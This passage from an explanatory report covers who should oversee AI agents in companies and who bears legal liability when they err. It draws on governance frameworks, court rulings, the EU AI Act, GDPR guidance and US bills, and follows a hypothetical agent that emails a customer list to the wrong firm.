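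The four groups are only an illustration, and a company that copied them would still have to name someone for each duty. PwC Singapore did this for a system of three agents that drafts research sections for internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the system has a legitimate purpose and remains accountable for its use. A technology risk team advises on access and controls. The team that built the system watches for changes to the model and handles updates, so users don't have to. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. The arrangement is clear, but these agents are easy to govern because a specialist reviews everything they write. The example doesn't show how to divide responsibility for an agent that acts without review, such as one that sends emails itself.

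Naming the people responsible isn't enough either. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, when they should intervene, where to escalate a problem, and what happened when the system misbehaved. For the wholesaler, one line might have been enough: after a second misaddressed email, the sales manager switches off outgoing email and tells the security team and the vendor the same day.

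The manager also has to be able to do without the agent. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that Singapore's May revision covers in more detail the loss of skills when agents take over entry-level work. If nobody in the sales department remembers how to prepare the Christmas mailing by hand, the manager will be slow to switch the agent off in November.

### Dividing duties with suppliers

The May revision also distinguishes companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build a finished product on it. The IMDA's chain runs from model developers through platform and system providers to deployers and users, with toolmakers alongside. One company can fill several of these roles. The IMDA recommends that contracts specify who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and that deployers ask vendors for logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent.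 A deployer that can't get these should consider another product or give the agent a narrower job.

Microsoft has turned this kind of advice into internal rules. The Deployer Chapter of its Responsible AI Standard covers AI applications that Microsoft buys from others, whether its own employees or outside users will use them. Applications that Microsoft builds fall under a separate Developer Chapter, partly because a company knows much more about how its own products were made. The Deployer Chapter has four objectives, which the wholesaler could apply to the database agent like this:

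| Microsoft's objective | What it would mean for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Assess the application | Read the vendor's account of its uses and limits; refuse any prohibited use |
| Deploy it in a trustworthy way | Consider likely misuse as well as intended use; add safeguards; record the remaining risk and why the company accepted it |
| Detect and respond to issues | Pilot the agent, monitor it, plan for incidents, and report problems to the vendor |
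| Inform users | Tell sales staff what the agent is for, where it fails and what protects them |

The most useful item is the written reason for accepting the remaining risk. Somebody at the wholesaler would have had to write that the agent could email the whole customer list to any address and that this was acceptable, and few managers would sign such a statement.

The chapter is new, and Microsoft has published no figures on how many purchases the chapter has led it to stop or change. Microsoft also has more bargaining power than most customers, so it can expect a vendor to work with it on a fault. A vendor may tell a mid-sized wholesaler that logs aren't available.

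Contracts often favour the vendor financially too. Goryachev, who writes about AI for business leaders, says a standard vendor contract caps damages at 12 months of fees. If the wholesaler pays $20,000 a year for the database and the leak costs it $150,000, it can recover at most $20,000 from the vendor. Goryachev also cites a March 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and the firm Testudo. It found that courts and regulators were putting the cost of AI failures on the companies that deploy AI, and that older insurance policies were not written for such failures. Gallagher Re may have a business interest in that finding, but the wholesaler would still be wise to check what its policy covers before it needs to claim.

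### Liability for acts done through software

Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a business liable for misleading statements by a chatbot on a medical practice's website. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. *AI and Liability* (Willison, 2026) notes that another German ruling held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries.

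All three cases concern what a system told people. The same reasoning probably extends to actions, since it would be odd if a company had to answer for its chatbot's false promise but not for its agent's misdirected email. But no court appears to have decided who pays when a company's agent sends records to the wrong firm, or how a deployer, a vendor and a model developer should split the cost. The Google ruling doesn't help with the split, because Google both developed and deployed the system.

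US law on people who act as agents for others also offers some guidance. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent orders 500 boxes too many and the wholesaler knowingly keeps and sells them, it will struggle to argue later that nobody approved the order.

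Vendors may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants brought discrimination claims against Workday, whose AI tools screen applicants for employers. A federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The court has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. If the theory succeeds, people harmed by a vendor's product could sue the vendor as well as the company that used it.

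Some commentary on *Amazon v. Perplexity* is more confident than the case justifies. Amazon sued over Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent, and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept Comet off its platform. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the order. Vaughn, in *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, interprets this as a ruling that users are liable for what their agents do. But according to Enterprise DNA (2026), the court sent the case back for further proceedings and left open whether users could be liable under the federal anti-hacking law. The ruling isn't a final decision, as Goryachev points out, and companies shouldn't plan around it yet.

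Where no special rule applies, an injured party usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that this is hard to show while standards for safe AI are still forming. One classic American test, from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, gives an idea of how a court might reason. A party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it prevents, weighted by the chance of that harm:

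B < P × L

Suppose a rule against large exports would cost the wholesaler $2,000 a year (B), and without it there is a 4% yearly chance (P) of a leak costing $150,000 (L). The expected loss is 0.04 × $150,000 = $6,000 a year, which is more than the rule would cost, so leaving it out was careless. In practice the two sides would argue about P, and the October emails would be strong evidence that the wholesaler should have known P wasn't tiny.

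The customers might not have to explain how the model chose the wrong Harlow. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from the circumstances when a self-driving car runs a red light. Emailing 4,000 customers' order histories to a firm that had no reason to receive them looks like a similar case.

### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's general definitions cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. The Act's requirements depend mainly on what the agent is used for, and the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement.

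Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect in late July, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Compliance guides written before then may therefore give the wrong date. Cooley, a law firm, sets out the current timetable, which includes these dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
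| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Transparency rules for new systems that deal with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The second row applies to almost any company in the EU that uses AI at work. Under the new wording, a deployer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

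The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the later duties of high-risk deployers. If the wholesaler used an agent to shortlist job applicants, from December 2027 it would have to:

- follow the developer's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and report if it appears to present a serious risk
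- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell employees and applicants that the agent is in use

The second duty would rule out giving oversight to a junior recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the agent. The wholesaler may need to keep logs for longer than six months for its own purposes, since a rejected applicant could complain after that.

None of these high-risk duties covers the Harlow email, because sending a customer list for a mailing isn't a high-risk use. This is a weakness of sorting agents by purpose, because an agent with a routine purpose and a wide action-space can do a lot of harm, as the wholesaler's leave agent did.

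### Data protection

Other European laws fill part of the gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies providing agents also have duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Steptoe thinks agents strain these overlapping laws, because liability rules usually assume clearly defined roles.

The GDPR would apply to the Harlow email if the list contained people in the EU. It places most duties on the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor", who acts on the controller's instructions. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, advised in 2025 that these roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopted guidance*. The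 wholesaler decided to use its customers' data for a mailing, so it is the controller. The database vendor is probably a processor. If the vendor also chose to keep the list to improve its own product, it could become a controller for that use.

The Spanish regulator gave similar advice about agents in February 2026. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the regulator wants companies to analyse these roles specifically when an agent uses outside services or is a service from another company. Controllers should also document where the data goes.

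In July 2026 CNIL and CIANum, France's council on AI and digital affairs, published a longer discussion, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. It gives the example of an email sent to the wrong recipient, where liability is hard to establish because the origin of the error is hard to trace. The two bodies insist that somebody must still be identifiable as the controller. They recommend that users be able to see, for each task, which personal data the agent used, which other agents and services took part, and in what order. Such a record would show that the agent had found two Harlows and had attached order histories nobody needed.

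The GDPR restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people if a machine such as an AI agent makes them alone, and a company can't escape this by having somebody click "approve". CNIL and CIANum cite a 2023 ruling by the EU's top court for the principle that a person's involvement must be real and able to change the result. An approver who takes eight seconds per request would probably not meet that standard.

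The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright stresses that the note isn't binding, and Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes it as exploratory. EU guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together were expected by the end of 2026.

For compensation, CNIL and CIANum point to ordinary French law on fault, contracts and damage caused by things in someone's keeping. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Its revised product liability rules allow claims over defective software without proof of carelessness, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. These rules compensate individuals for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so they would be little help to customers whose details were leaked.

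### American laws and proposals

Three US states have passed laws on advanced AI, but these bind large developers, not the ordinary companies that use agents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the dates and duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

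The wholesaler has no duties under any of the three laws. It may benefit indirectly, because a published framework or audit could help it choose a supplier. But these laws mostly cover disclosure and safety procedures, and don't settle who compensates the customers on the Harlow list.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That seems right for the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim had no part in the test and no way to prevent it. It is less suited to the Harlow email because, depending on how Congress defined an unintended action, the model developer might have to pay for a leak that the sales manager and the vendor were much better placed to stop. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its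 measures would take 18 months to start.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would move in the opposite direction. According to the Illinois General Assembly's summary, *SB3444* (2026), it would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Such harms include death or serious injury to 100 or more people and at least $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill and would be among the companies it protects. A developer that was careless but not reckless could avoid paying for a disaster, which seems like a lot of protection in return for publishing two documents.

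### Where liability should fall

The case for holding the deployer liable starts with the deployer's own choices. The wholesaler decided to use the agent, gave it the customer list and gained from the time it saved. Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a company should stand by what its agents say, whether those agents are people or software. If companies could escape liability by blaming AI, they would have a reason to replace careful employees with unreliable software. The rule is also easy for victims to use, because they know which company they dealt with and don't have to investigate its suppliers. A company can also decline to use an agent it doesn't trust.

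The main difficulty is that the deployer may be unable to find or fix the fault, because only the developer can test and change the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, makes this argument in a model bill that would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

A fix can cost far less when the supplier makes it than when each customer makes its own. Suppose the database vendor has 5,000 customers like the wholesaler. If each spends $2,000 on its own rule against bad exports, they spend $10 million in total. The vendor could instead spend $200,000, or $40 per customer, to make the agent ask which Harlow the user means. But when the deployers bear the whole loss, the vendor has little reason to make the change unless those customers notice the problem and threaten to leave. The same applies to a model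 developer whose training could make such mistakes less likely across thousands of products.

But the vendor's question would not have kept the order histories out of the attachment, and the model developer couldn't have known that the wholesaler allowed exports to any address. A developer that had to pay for the harm caused by every customer's careless permissions would raise its prices or forbid useful work, and its customers would have less reason to be careful. The RISE Act, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill, partly reflects this concern. VentureBeat reports that it would protect developers who are open about their models, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for how they use the models.

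The case for holding the developer liable is much stronger for catastrophes. A wholesaler can't pay for a disaster that injures thousands of people, so making it liable would neither compensate the victims nor deter the developer. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophic harm even without proof of carelessness. It would also void contracts that make other companies cover those developers' losses.

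Shared liability is meant to give each party a reason to fix what it controls. The institute's product bill takes this approach, according to the Future of Life Institute summary. Developers, distributors and deployers could be "jointly and severally liable", meaning a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That company then recovers the others' shares. Each share depends on how much the company contributed to the harm.

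Suppose a court divided the $150,000 cost of the Harlow leak like this:

| Party | Share of the harm | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | 50% | $75,000 |
| Database vendor | 40% | $60,000 |
| Model developer | 10% | $15,000 |

The customers could collect everything from the wholesaler, which would then claim $75,000 from the other two. If the $20,000 cap in the vendor's contract applied, the wholesaler would recover only $35,000 and bear $115,000 itself. The model bill voids contracts that shift liability from developers of the most advanced models to others. The database vendor isn't one of those developers, so its cap might well still apply.

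Sharing is the fairest of the three rules for ordinary harms but the most expensive to apply. Somebody has to prove who contributed what, and the companies may spend more on lawyers than the leak cost. Proving this is even harder if Harlow Packaging has its own agent, which opens the attachment and copies the customers into a sales campaign. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between different organisations' agents are beyond any single organisation's control.

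The best rule for a case like the Harlow email is probably to let the customers claim from the wholesaler, and to let the wholesaler recover from its suppliers for faults it couldn't have found or prevented. That keeps the customers out of the dispute between the wholesaler and its suppliers, and still gives the vendor a reason to stop its agent from guessing. The wholesaler would need the vendor's logs to prove its claim, so it should secure a right to them before signing the contract.
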